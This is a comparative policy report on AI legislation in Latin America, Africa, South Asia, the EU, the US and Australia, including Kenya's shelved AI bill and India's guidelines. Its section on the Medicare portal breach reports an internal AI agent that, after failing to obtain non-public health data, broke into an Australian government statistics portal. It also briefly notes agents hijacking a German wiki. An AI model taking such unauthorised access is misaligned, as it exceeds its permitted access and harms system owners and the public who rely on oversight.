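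PL 2338/2023 has been stuck in the Chamber of Deputies, Brazil's lower house, since it left the Senate. The Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, and the bill's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, agreed that Ribeiro would deliver an opinion on 19 May 2026 and deputies would vote on 27 May. TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026) attributes the repeated delays that followed to political deadlock, disagreement over sensitive provisions and the election calendar. In June, Motta made a vote conditional on agreement with the Senate, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*. By mid-July, the vote had been postponed until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). On 5 November, after the presidential runoff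 on 25 October, Caldero's *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026) still described the bill as being before the Chamber.

Motta has a practical reason to want the Senate's agreement. According to Barbieri Advogados' *Brazil's AI Act*, the bill must return to the Senate for another vote if deputies change the text significantly. The law firm also explains that the government had to send Congress a second bill in December 2025 because only the executive may propose new administrative bodies under Brazilian law, so the senators could not properly create the system to enforce their own rules. The second bill, PL 6237/2025, divides the work among the data protection authority (ANPD), sector regulators and committees of experts and civil society, according to Digital Policy Alert. Congress has to combine the two bills before or during the Chamber's vote.

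Brazil has some binding rules in the meantime. The telecommunications regulator requires operators that use AI to follow eight principles, including non-discrimination and transparency. In February 2026 the Federal Council of Medicine adopted a resolution, due to take effect in August, that leaves the final say on diagnosis and treatment to the doctor. It also forbids AI systems from communicating a diagnosis directly to a patient. Until the end of December, the ANPD is supervising a sandbox, a controlled trial in which three companies test AI products. TozziniFreire describes this as regulation through several channels. These measures give some protection to patients and phone customers, but none to job applicants rejected by recruitment software.

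A separate bill on AI and consumers would fill part of that gap. The Chamber's science and technology committee approved it on 23 June 2026, combining three earlier proposals, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). Companies would have to tell consumers clearly when they are dealing with AI. Consumers refused credit by an automated system could ask which criteria it used, within the limits of trade secrecy, then appeal and have a person review the decision. Consumers could also have their personal data deleted from training sets, except for credit records. The bill covers only everyday harm and is still at an early stage, with approval from one committee.

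The same committee approved PL 6706/25, which would make clear that data protection rules also apply to data that AI systems use, according to Gazeta Digital's *Comissão aprova regra sobre uso de dados por inteligência artificial*. If the general law stalls for another year, narrow bills like these two may become law first.

Chile's AI bill shows how much a change of government can alter a pending bill. The previous president, Gabriel Boric, backed a version that deals with everyday harm and closely follows the EU's AI Act. It has four levels of risk and would prohibit social scoring, harmful manipulation and, with narrow exceptions, live facial recognition in public places, according to CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley*. Systems used in education, employment, health and public order would face strict limits. A new body would audit high-risk systems and could impose fines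 of up to 20,000 monthly tax units, or about $1.4 million at early December's exchange rate.

T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026) reported in August that Ximena Lincolao, President José Antonio Kast's science minister, had called Boric's bill "incongruous" and looked instead to the United States and Singapore. Experts warned that it would be difficult to cut red tape without leaving rights unprotected, according to *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno* (Corvalán, 2026). In Cooperativa's *Lincolao llama a dejar el miedo en debate de la IA* (2026), Lincolao called the choice between innovation and safety a false dilemma and promised a flexible law without risk categories. She also argued that a country should experiment itself rather than only watch others do so.

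Officials in the finance ministry, the president's team of advisers and the ministry that handles relations with Congress also objected to Lincolao's draft on technical, legal and fiscal grounds, according to Cooperativa's *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026). One objection was the cost of a tax break that would have let technology companies write off their whole investment at once.

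In November, tired of waiting, the science committee of Chile's Senate voted unanimously to proceed with Boric's bill and set a provisional deadline of 4 December for amendments. The government filed its substitute that day. According to Olmos and Rivera (2026), in *Ministra Lincolao sobre indicación sustitutiva al proyecto de ley de IA*, the substitute would focus on the state's own role, leave penalties to other laws and let companies develop and use AI without prior authorisation. The tax incentives and the use of copyrighted works remain open for debate. The Senate therefore has two very different texts before it, though they would count as a single pending AI bill.

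In July, Chilean deputies gave general approval to another bill, on deepfakes and "digital integrity", with 128 votes in favour, according to Cooperativa's *Diputados aprobaron en general proyecto que regula la IA* (2026). Chile's new data protection law is due to take effect in December 2026, but in October a Senate committee backed a one-year delay to give companies, public bodies and the new data protection agency more time, according to Senado de Chile's *Protección de datos personales* (2026).

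Peru already has a general AI law, though it gets far less attention than Brazil or Chile. Congress passed Law 31814 in July 2023, mainly to promote the use of AI for economic and social development. The law is short and imposes few duties. A September 2025 regulation prohibits some uses, classes others as high-risk and phases in further duties sector by sector. Both are binding and address everyday harm. Peru's modest law may protect people better than an ambitious bill that has not passed elsewhere, though that depends on whether Peruvian officials can enforce it.

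Colombia's government sent Congress a risk-based AI bill in July 2025, a few months after adopting a national AI policy that sets out investments and plans to 2030. A 2025 law also raises the penalty for impersonating someone using AI. The Constitutional Court had already ruled in 2024 that judges may use AI tools, but must be open about using them and may not let them replace human reasoning.

### Africa

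Nigeria, which ranks highest in Africa on GIRAI, has a 2025 national AI strategy but no general AI law. The strategy is soft law and focuses largely on skills, including training for teachers. Media Rights Agenda's *Global AI Governance Report Highlights Nigeria's Progress* notes that the index's researchers found the Nigeria Data Protection Act of 2023 to be one of the country's main strengths. The act requires a parent's or guardian's consent before anyone processes a child's data, and it prohibits decisions about people based solely on automated processing. A 2025 directive adds safeguards for children and other vulnerable people.

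A Nigerian bank that lets software reject loan applicants with no human involved can therefore already be breaking the law. The act protects applicants much less when a bank clerk approves whatever the software recommends, because the decision is no longer fully automated. It also does not cover the testing of frontier models. Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian freedom of expression group, is among those calling for AI rules with independent oversight and more openness about automated decisions.

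South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act restricts fully automated decisions, and companies have had to comply since July 2021. The government also published a non-binding AI policy framework for comment in 2024. Egypt launched the second edition of its national AI strategy in January 2025. It passed a data protection law in 2020 but did not issue the regulations needed to apply it until November 2025.

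Rwanda's cabinet approved a national AI policy in 2023, earlier than most governments. The policy is not legally binding. It aims to make the country a centre for AI research and covers skills, data, computing power and ethical guidelines. Unlike most of the larger African countries, Kenya has a dedicated AI bill.

The African Union, which includes all 55 African states, adopted a Continental AI Strategy in July 2024. It recommends that governments build up data, computing power and skills, reduce AI's risks to rights and cultures, and work together on rules. Unlike the EU, the African Union has no general power to pass laws that apply directly in its member states, so governments don't have to follow the strategy. The strategy is mainly about development and everyday harm. It may still save small ministries some drafting work, and it gives African negotiators a common text to cite.

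### South Asia

No country in South Asia had a general AI law by the end of 2025, and India's guidelines are voluntary. Pakistan's cabinet approved a National AI Policy in July 2025, with a target of training a million people in AI by 2030 and plans for a council to oversee the work. The policy mentions ethics and data security but creates no offences or penalties. In 2024, a Pakistani senator had introduced a bill to regulate AI that would have set up a national commission with the power to fine companies. Nepal's cabinet approved a national AI policy in August 2025, and Bangladesh published a draft of one in 2024.

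Sri Lanka has a strategy and a data protection act, which Parliament passed in 2022. The act gives people a right to ask for a review of an automated decision that affects them seriously. But the government postponed the act's main provisions in March 2025, days before they were due to start. The EU and Chile have also delayed or considered delaying rules already in law, and gave much the same reason, that companies and officials were not ready. European companies preparing for the AI Act at least have firm dates to work towards, whereas a Sri Lankan turned down by a lender's software in 2025 could not yet use the right to a review and had no date for when it would begin.

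### Instruments compared

The dates in the table are those of the latest step described above. Policies and bills with older dates may have moved since.

| Country or body | Instrument | Legal force | Risk covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act | Binding; high-risk duties start December 2027 and August 2028 | Both |
| Italy | Law 132 of 2025 | Binding since October 2025 | Everyday harm |
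| United Kingdom | Manchester Compact | Proposed in November 2026; no government bill | Mainly frontier risk |
| United States: California | SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | Frontier risk |
| United States: New York | RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Frontier risk |
| United States: Illinois | Human Rights Act; frontier law | Binding; frontier audits start January 2028 | Both |
| United States: federal | White House Accord | Voluntary; signed September 2026 | Mainly frontier risk |
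| United States: federal | FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts | Two bills and a discussion draft, December 2026 | Frontier risk |
| Canada | Code on generative AI | Voluntary since 2023; AI bill lapsed January 2025 | Both |
| Brazil | PL 2338/2023 | Pending in the Chamber, November 2026 | Mainly everyday harm |
| Brazil | AI consumer bill | Pending; one committee approved it in June 2026 | Everyday harm |
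| Chile | AI bill and government substitute | Pending in the Senate, December 2026 | Everyday harm |
| Peru | Law 31814 and its regulation | Binding; regulation issued September 2025 | Everyday harm |
| Colombia | Government AI bill | Sent to Congress in July 2025 | Mainly everyday harm |
| Nigeria | National AI strategy | Soft law, 2025 | Mainly everyday harm |
| Nigeria | Data Protection Act | Binding since 2023 | Everyday harm |
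| Egypt | National AI strategy, second edition | Soft law, January 2025 | Mainly everyday harm |
| South Africa | Protection of Personal Information Act | Binding since July 2021 | Everyday harm |
| Rwanda | National AI policy | Soft law, 2023 | Mainly everyday harm |
| African Union | Continental AI Strategy | Soft law, July 2024 | Mainly everyday harm |
| Pakistan | National AI Policy | Soft law, July 2025 | Mainly everyday harm |
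| Bangladesh | National AI policy | Draft soft law, 2024 | Mainly everyday harm |
| Sri Lanka | Data protection act | Passed in 2022; main provisions postponed in March 2025 | Everyday harm |
| Nepal | National AI policy | Soft law, August 2025 | Mainly everyday harm |

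## The view that debate follows AI companies and large markets

The EU, three American states and South Korea have laws on frontier AI, and most of the world has none. One explanation is that governments differ in their power to make developers comply. A government has this power over companies on its own territory and over foreign companies that depend on customers there. A government with neither kind of company could not enforce such a law, so its legislators have good reason to spend their time on something else.

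### The argument from leverage

California can enforce SB 53 because many of the companies the law covers are in the state. If a developer hid a safety incident, state lawyers could sue the developer, obtain its records, question its staff and collect a fine.

Suppose that Maravia, the invented country with the voice-cloning fraud, copied SB 53 word for word. Its officials could ask an AI company in San Francisco for a risk assessment, and the company could ignore them. A Maravian court could impose a fine, but American courts generally do not collect fines for foreign governments. Maravia could block the company's chatbot, but that would affect the company very little and deprive Maravians of a useful tool.

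Concentration may even be efficient, because a developer trains a model once and then offers it in most of the world. If evaluators in London find that a new model helps people make biological weapons, and the developer fixes the problem before release, people in Lagos and Dhaka are safer too, even though their governments spent nothing on the tests. Few experts can run such tests, and having 190 governments repeat them would waste those experts' time.

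Adan argues for including more countries in AI talks but presents the opposing case fairly. Few countries host leading AI companies, so agreement among those few might remove much of the global risk, and a small group can agree faster than a large one. Other governments can join later, as they did in talks on a global minimum tax rate, which began in the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and the G20 and grew to include more than 130 countries.

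### Where the developers and computers are

The argument depends on the fact that frontier AI is concentrated in a few places. According to Stanford HAI, developers in the United States had released 1,618 publicly documented models by 2025, and developers in China had released 849. Europe and Central Asia together had 666, Canada 125, South Asia 21 and Latin America 2. The count includes small models but is incomplete. It has no total for Sub-Saharan Africa, although researchers have built models for several African languages.

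Frontier AI development is even more concentrated. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* estimated in August 2026 that the United States and China accounted for nearly all the computing used to train frontier models. A chart in the bank MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) puts the American share of frontier computing power at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at under 5%. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A government that could compel those five companies would therefore have influence over most of the supply. But Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that companies can build data centres abroad, which gives the host countries some leverage too.

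Evidence from within the United States is mixed. California received $218 billion of the $285.9 billion that private investors put into American AI in 2025, according to The Next Web (2026), and it has passed more than twice as many AI laws as any other state. Other states fit this view less well. Washington State, home of Microsoft and Amazon, has passed 12 AI laws, half as many as Utah, while Maryland ranks second to California with 28. California is also the most populous state, and its legislature may pass more laws on every subject. Company location seems to explain which state wrote the first American frontier law better than it explains how many AI laws a state passes.

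### Witnesses before Congress

Lawmakers who have AI companies in their country can also question their representatives in person. Stanford HAI counted 5 witnesses at US congressional hearings on AI in 2017, 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. Industry's share grew from 13% in the Congress of 2017–18 to 37% in the one that began in 2025, while government's share fell from 35% to 10% and universities' from 26% to 15%. The share from a mixed category that includes civil society and non-profits rose from 26% to 38%, about the same as industry's.

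These figures fit the view that debate follows AI companies, whose executives can explain the technology to legislators and care a great deal about what the resulting laws say. The timing suggests another cause as well. Google and OpenAI were American companies long before 2022, but the number of witnesses jumped only after ChatGPT's release that November made AI familiar to the public.

More industry witnesses don't necessarily mean more attention to safety. A company may send someone to ask for rules, to argue against them or to talk about competition with China. National security and defence drew 74 witnesses between 2017 and 2025, second only to general AI governance with 113. Stanford HAI has no matching count for other parliaments, so its figures show that American attention grew but not whether it grew faster than attention in Brazil or India.

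### How the Brussels effect works

The EU has little of the world's AI computing power, so its leverage must come mainly from its customers. The legal scholar Anu Bradford, who named the Brussels effect, explained how a rule for the European market can change products elsewhere without a treaty. Gmeiner (2026) sets out the reasoning in *The Brussels Effect and the Limits of Artificial Intelligence Governance*.

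1. The market is too valuable to leave. The EU has about 450 million consumers, according to Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*.
2. The EU can enforce its rules, and they are stricter than those elsewhere. A company can therefore satisfy the EU and other governments with the same product.
3. Building and maintaining two versions of the product costs more than offering the strict version to everyone.
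4. The company follows the EU's rules everywhere.

Brookings gives the example of websites that ask visitors worldwide for permission to use cookies, because their owners found it simpler to use one process for everyone than a separate one for Europeans.

This reasoning can fail, as an example with invented figures shows. An AI company makes €900 million a year in Europe, and meeting the EU's rules there would cost €100 million, so it stays. Developing and testing a separate European version would cost another €60 million a year, while following the European rules everywhere would cost another €40 million, mostly because of slower releases in other markets. The company therefore follows them everywhere, and its users in Peru get European protections. If slower releases cost €80 million instead, the company would build the separate version, and its Peruvian users would not get those protections.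 If a country where the company makes only €2 million a year imposed the same rules on its own, the company would leave that country.

The cost of a second version also depends on the kind of rule. When a developer tests a model for dangerous abilities and fixes what it finds, everyone who uses that model benefits. But a developer can switch on a warning label, or block the reading of employees' emotions, in some countries and not others with little more than a software setting. An incident report sent to an office in Brussels may never reach one in Nairobi. The Brussels effect should therefore be strongest for rules on how developers build and test models. Small countries also have the most trouble enforcing these rules themselves, which is a point in favour of the division of labour.

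Gmeiner adds that any large market with stricter rules, including the United States, could have the same effect as Europe. India has about three times as many people as the EU, but a market's influence on a company depends on how much money the company would lose by leaving. Smaller countries could pool their markets, but they would need a common rule that binds them all.

### Whether the AI Act has had this effect

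Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, distinguishes four meanings of "Brussels effect", one of which is that some EU laws apply directly to companies abroad. The AI Act, for example, covers an American company if people in the EU use what its system produces, but it doesn't oblige the company to protect anyone in Peru. For people outside Europe, it matters more whether companies extend the protections voluntarily and whether other legislatures copy the law.

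The best figures on companies come from a Thomson Reuters Foundation study of 2,973 firms. Hajdari (2026), in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, reports that 47% of the firms citing the Act have their headquarters outside the EU. But only 13% of all the firms had a formal AI governance framework, and only 53% of those mentioned the Act, so the 47% comes to about 96 companies, or 3% of the sample. Around a third of them are American. The foundation describes the Act's effect as "not yet broad-based".

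Even those 96 companies are weak evidence of a Brussels effect. Many probably sell in Europe and have to comply there anyway. The study also measured what companies disclose, and a company can cite the Act in an annual report without changing anything for its users. Only 12.4% of the firms had a policy requiring a person to review individual AI decisions.

The Center for AI Policy's *The EU AI Act and Brussels Effect* (August 2024) predicted that large American companies would stay in the EU and generally comply with the Act at home too. But *Is there still a Brussels effect for artificial intelligence?* (2025) found the effect less apparent for AI than it had been for e-commerce and social media.

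Companies sometimes make separate versions of a product for different markets. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, argues that the Act may yet become a global benchmark. But it acknowledges that some American firms responded to earlier EU digital laws by redesigning only their European services, which left users elsewhere without the new protections.

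Other companies have withheld products from Europe. According to FII Institute, which hosts conferences for investors, the largest provider of open-source models held back EU releases in 2024 and 2025 because of regulatory risk. The institute also cites a survey of more than 1,000 technology firms in which nearly 60% of EU and British developers reported launch delays and a third had removed features to comply with rules. The exact percentages are of limited use because the survey combines developers inside and outside the EU and cannot isolate the effect of the AI Act. But if companies can profitably skip a European launch, the EU market is not large enough to make them release every product there.

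Few legislatures have copied the EU's AI Act. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found that only Peru had done so and that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. Canada's bill has since lapsed, Brazil's is still pending, and Chile's government wants to replace its own European-style bill. South Korea's law uses the EU's language of risk and transparency but does not require outside audits before launch, and its fines are capped at 30 million won, or about €21,000. CEPA attributes the Act's limited adoption to its complexity, its up-front costs for companies, and the EU's decision to move before international talks had produced common standards.

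It is still early to judge the Act because most high-risk duties have been postponed. Companies have not yet had to pay the full cost of complying, so they have had less reason to choose between making one version of a product and making two.

### Rules that need no local developer

Leverage over developers matters much less for rules about how people use AI. If a bank in Nairobi uses an American model to reject loan applicants, Kenya's regulators can require the bank to explain its decisions because it operates under a Kenyan licence. A court can order a hospital to compensate a patient whom its software misdiagnosed. A ministry can refuse to buy a system unless the seller documents how it works, which requires no new power over anyone abroad.

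Stanford HAI finds that AI applications are less concentrated than models or computing power, which gives more countries room to act. In sub-Saharan Africa, for example, investment leans towards financial applications, with South Africa in the lead, so financial regulators there have local firms to supervise.

A defender of the leverage view could reply that the Kenyan bank cannot inspect a foreign developer's training data, and so cannot really show that its model treats applicants fairly. This is partly right, but the bank can test the model's decisions on its own applicants, demand information in the contract, or choose another supplier. Leverage therefore explains the short list of frontier AI laws quite well, but it is a poor explanation for differences in rules on everyday harm. It gives no reason for a country without developers to lack a law on hiring software, and several such countries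 have bills or rules of that kind.

The division of labour also has a weakness in handling severe risk, the problem it is meant to address. Adan expects AI abilities to spread as development gets cheaper, so that agreement among the countries that develop AI today will protect people less and less. Biological design tools, which can help with making weapons, need comparatively little computing power. If one country fails to stop their publication, people everywhere could be in danger. Countries with no frontier company may therefore need rules and expertise before they seem to have anyone to regulate.

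### The Medicare portal breach

A country that leaves rules for frontier AI to others also depends on foreign companies to tell it when something goes wrong, as Australia, a rich ally of the United States, found in 2026.

In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reported that the portal held totals for health spending and drug subsidies, and that the government said the agent had accessed no personal information.

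OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. On 10 September, it emailed an inbox that the agency running Medicare keeps for security tips from the public, and staff found the message the next day. The news reached the Prime Minister's office roughly 92 days after the breach. Of those days, 54 passed before OpenAI recorded the incident, another 29 before it told anyone in Australia, and nine inside the Australian government. Australia's own security agencies had not noticed the intrusion.

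Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese acknowledged the direct damage was small. But the incident exposes a gap in the division of labour. OpenAI had not sold this agent to anyone in Australia, so a rule about products on the Australian market might not have covered it. SB 53 requires developers to report critical incidents to an office in California, which is of little help to the Australian government, and the harm fell far short of the law's definition of a catastrophe.

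It is less clear that Australia waited because it lacked leverage. According to Nolan (2026), OpenAI agents also hijacked a German wiki site in 2026, and the company confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. Germany belongs to a market of 450 million people, but it did not get prompt disclosure either. A large market probably gives little protection until a specific duty to report exists and somebody enforces it.

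Australia now plans to create such a duty. In April 2026 the Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still described existing laws as the foundation for dealing with AI risks. Ministers had begun to talk of tighter rules before they learned of the breach, and by November they were proposing an AI safety regulator. The regulator could penalise companies that break mandatory safety rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cyber incidents quickly.

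A government review also suggested a new offence of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent one's AI model from acting harmfully. Existing criminal law fits such cases poorly. The lawyer Blaine Hattie explains in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) that an AI agent cannot legally have intent or knowledge, so prosecutors would have to prove that the company had either, even if nobody at the company foresaw what the agent did.

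Australia has no leading frontier developer, but it has things that developers want. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) lists several. OpenAI and a local company plan to build a large data centre in Sydney, and Anthropic and a local partner plan an even larger one in Queensland. Both projects still needed government approval in September. Australia also refuses to let AI companies train on copyrighted work without negotiating licences. The main risk is retaliation from the US government, which already objects to Australia's social media rules.

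This kind of bargaining gives leverage to some countries without AI developers, but only where companies are keen to build. It can also give companies leverage over governments, as in Maravia, where the hope of a data centre helped keep the voice-cloning bill from a vote.

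## The view that governments put development and capacity first

Another explanation for the lack of AI laws in some countries is that many governments want their people to have AI before they restrict it, and have too few trained officials to enforce restrictions anyway. Politicians in Kenya and India gave reasons like these for holding off on a general AI law, though India's government has since begun to change its mind. Kenya has no AI law even for companies its regulators have power over, such as a Nairobi bank that uses software to turn down borrowers, so a lack of leverage over foreign developers can't be the whole explanation.

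### The case for waiting to legislate

In a district without a radiologist, a program that reads chest X-rays may be worth having even if it makes more mistakes than a radiologist would, because most patients would otherwise get no reading. A hospital in Vienna has to compare the same program with the radiologists on its staff. The health ministers responsible for these two places could care equally about patients and still disagree about how much testing to require before the program is used.

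Many countries also lack what people need to use AI at all. More than half a billion people in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity. Citizen Digital's *Senate Bill seeks establishment of AI Commissioner office with Ksh.5M fine* cites a January 2026 Microsoft report that put AI use in Kenya at 8.1%, higher than in neighbouring countries. When so few people use a technology, a government can reasonably think that slow adoption harms its citizens more than the technology's faults do. The argument is weaker for people whom banks and employers assess with AI, because they suffer from its mistakes without having chosen to use it.

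An unenforceable law may also do more harm than no law. Careful companies pay to comply, while careless ones ignore the law and undercut them. Borrowers and patients may trust a system because the law requires an inspection, even though nobody inspects it.

Waiting also lets a government learn from other countries' mistakes. A country that had copied the AI Act's high-risk duties and deadlines in 2024 would have required its companies to comply in August 2026 without the technical standards that the EU was still waiting for.

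While a government waits, AI harms some people, such as a shopkeeper who can't get a loan because of a faulty credit score. The case for delay is therefore much stronger when the government uses the time to train inspectors than when it only promotes the technology.

### What Kenya's bill proposed

Senator Karen Nyamu's Artificial Intelligence Bill would create an independent AI commissioner, according to the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026). The commissioner could inspect premises, demand records, summon witnesses and impose fines. The commissioner would also sort AI systems into four risk levels. Using a system at the top level, "unacceptable risk", would be a crime unless regulations made an exception. The high-risk level would cover systems in critical sectors, including health, education, agriculture, finance, employment and public administration.

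Companies that supply or use a high-risk system would have to assess its risks and its effects on human rights before deploying it. They would also have to keep its datasets and documentation, make its decisions explainable and get consent before using anyone's likeness or voice. A qualified person would need the power to override any of the system's decisions that could affect rights or safety. Providers whose systems affect employment would have to estimate job losses and help retrain workers.

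A Nairobi start-up that adapts a free, open-source model to advise farmers on crop disease could well be in the high-risk group, since agriculture is on the list. But Ngugi (2026), in *Senate Introduces an AI Bill That Proposes an AI Commissioner*, points out that Kenyan developers who adapt such models often don't have the information to document how the original developers trained them. If the start-up launched without the required risk assessment, it could be fined up to 5 million shillings (about $39,000). The people responsible, including any director who knew of the offence and failed to exercise due diligence, could go to prison for up to two years.

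The same maximum would apply to someone who ran a banned system or spread a harmful deepfake. Orembo (2026), in *What Kenya's AI Bill Gets Wrong About Political Expression*, objects that the bill copies the EU's risk levels but doesn't match penalties to them. A government's mass surveillance system and a satirical image of a politician could lead to the same sentence. The EU's AI Act uses administrative fines, with the highest reserved for banned practices and lower limits for small companies.

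Orembo's criticism is slightly overstated, because the Senate's digest lists a lower maximum penalty, 1 million shillings or six months in prison, for failing to disclose how a system works. But the bill still makes this a crime. Its fixed maximums would also hurt small companies most, since a $39,000 fine could close the start-up but would hardly affect a multinational. Ngugi reports that fines could instead be a percentage of turnover, which would reduce this problem, but the digest lists no such penalty.

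The commissioner's office would have been hard to staff and pay for. The commissioner would need a master's degree, ten years' experience in a relevant field and ten years managing institutions. The office would depend on money from the National Assembly, grants and its own income, but Kihaki writes in *AI budget gap raises election preparedness fears* that the government has no dedicated AI budget. Ngugi warns about the cost of three new bodies. The Senate's digest lists only two, and one is an advisory committee that would have to meet only four times a year, so the cost might be lower than Ngugi suggests.

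### The case for the bill

The bill's supporters argue that Kenyans already live with the effects of AI. Nyamu told a radio station in March that Parliament had passed the existing laws before anyone could foresee those effects, according to The Standard, a Kenyan newspaper. "We can't be consumers of AI without regulating it," she said, warning of false information and lost jobs. She has also cited the harassment of female politicians with AI-generated images.

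On 6 February, two weeks before the bill was published, the High Court also issued an order in response to an urgent petition. The petitioners argued that the lack of safeguards for high-risk AI threatened rights such as privacy and equality, according to the technology news site iAfrica.

Supporters also want someone to answer for automated decisions. Monyango argues in *Inside Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill and the fight for accountability* that institutions must remain accountable when AI influences hiring, lending and insurance. Ngugi criticizes the bill's design but considers it justified on this point. Under the bill, a rejected borrower could get a plain-language explanation and ask for a person to review the decision.

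This is the best argument for the bill, because Kenya would regulate only where it can enforce the rules. The argument is weaker, however, if existing law already protects the borrower. Ngugi wrote in the spring that no rules governed such decisions, but acknowledged in October that the Data Protection Act of 2019 gives borrowers some protection.

### Why the committee advised against it

Kenya's Senate technology committee rejected the AI bill in October. *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that members feared heavy fines, criminal liability and continuing compliance duties would push local developers out of a young market. Ngugi finds the concern reasonable because the country's AI sector consists largely of start-ups with thin margins and no legal departments. The problems the bill was meant to address remain unsolved.

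A Kenyan Senate committee formally advised the Senate not to proceed with the Artificial Intelligence Bill and to wait for a national policy before legislating, Whitehead (2026) reported on 4 December in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*. The Senate will make the final decision. The bill had passed its first reading in April and was awaiting its second, according to the tracker Mzalendo's *The Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2026).

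The timing of Nyamu's bill probably contributed to this advice. Concern about penalties doesn't fully explain it, since senators could have amended the bill to cut the fines, remove the prison terms or exempt small companies. When the bill reached the Senate, the technology ministry and KICTANet, a Kenyan network on technology policy, were already consulting on a national policy. Orembo, who favours finishing that process first, sees a risk that a bill from a single senator will conflict with the government's plans. In 2023 the Robotics Society of Kenya had asked Parliament for a law requiring people working in AI and robotics to register. Technology experts opposed it, and that bill never got past a draft.

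allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reported that in late July the ministry invited comments on a draft Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies Policy, with a deadline of 4 August. This consultation was separate from the Senate's on the bill. The ministry listed the policy's aims as innovation, digital infrastructure, skills, sustainable development, economic resilience and "strategic autonomy". The minister, William Kabogo, said public comments would also shape how Kenya protects fundamental rights. The listed aims are mostly about development, which fits the view that access comes first, but the ministry also presented the policy as a framework for governing AI.

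A rejected borrower cannot enforce a policy of this kind. Kenya also holds a general election in 2027. If the government has to finish its policy before anyone drafts another bill, new rules on political deepfakes may well come after the vote.

### Easy and difficult enforcement

Kenya's recent history supports the worry that a law can do harm when officials lack the means to apply it properly, though the harm comes partly from laws being too easy to enforce. Orembo describes several cases under existing law. Prosecutors charged a university student, David Mokaya, in 2024 for posting an AI-generated image of a presidential coffin, and a court acquitted him only in early 2026. In May 2025, police arrested Rose Njeri, a software developer who had built a tool for citizens to email a parliamentary committee their objections to a finance bill.

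Auditing a credit-scoring model takes statisticians, access to loan records and months of work, whereas a few police officers can arrest a student. If Parliament passed a broad AI law before the commissioner had any specialists, the state might enforce the law's deepfake offence against critics but not its rules for lenders. Orembo proposes an explicit exemption for satire and civic commentary, which would reduce this danger even before the state hired anyone.

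### India's choice of guidelines

India's government published its AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025 and said it did not need a general AI law at that stage. According to JSA's *India Artificial Intelligence Governance Guidelines*, the drafting committee took seven principles, including "innovation over restraint", from a report on AI in finance by a committee of the Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank.

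The guidelines ask companies to adopt voluntary privacy and security measures and to set up ways for people to report harm from AI. *Don't need separate law for AI*, Singit's repost of a news report, also describes a plan for an Indian method of assessing risk, based on evidence of harm there. This could help regulators notice problems that European or American risk lists omit. But people may not report harm if they don't know AI played a part in a decision, so a lack of reports would be poor evidence that a system is safe.

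India's government left enforcement to existing regulators, who apply laws on information technology, data protection and particular sectors. Its AI guidelines do not provide for independent audits, appeals or oversight bodies, according to the Press Information Bureau (2025), the government's press office. An Indian jobseeker who suspected that hiring software had discriminated against her could complain to the company. If the company dismissed her complaint, the guidelines would give her no way to take it further, though existing law might.

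Ministers said they took this approach mainly because they wanted companies and public bodies to adopt AI quickly and doubted that a statute would make AI safe. According to Zee Business' *India to take techno-legal path on AI, prioritise innovation over regulation*, Ashwini Vaishnaw, the technology minister, contrasted India with places that treat safety as a legal problem. He called India's approach "techno-legal" and pointed to its AI Safety Institute, a virtual network that develops technical tools and testing methods. Storyboard18's *India unlikely to rush new AI regulations, will use DPDP Act* (2025) reported that in December 2025 S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, was still inclined to avoid new legislation unless it was absolutely necessary.

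### India's change of position

India's first binding duties specific to AI took effect on 20 February 2026. According to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in India*, they cover deepfakes and other realistic synthetic media and apply only to online intermediaries such as social media platforms. The government issued them as rules under the Information Technology Act of 2000, so Parliament didn't have to pass a new law.

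Vaishnaw went further on 11 June, telling a news agency that India needed a new AI law because AI had changed the world so much since the 2000 act (Nadkarni, *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, 2026). On 9 July Krishnan said that the government would consult interested groups and begin drafting. By August it had not settled the proposed law's form or scope (Nadkarni, *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, next month's instalment, 2026). India still governs AI through guidelines and existing law, but its ministers no longer argue that these are enough.

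Capacity can't explain this change, because India did not gain many new inspectors between December and June. Its ministers seem to have changed their minds about whether existing laws could deal with new systems. They had good reason for doubt, because the guidelines depend heavily on the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, which does not take full effect until 13 May 2027. For the first 18 months, people could not rely on one of the main laws that supposedly made a new one unnecessary.

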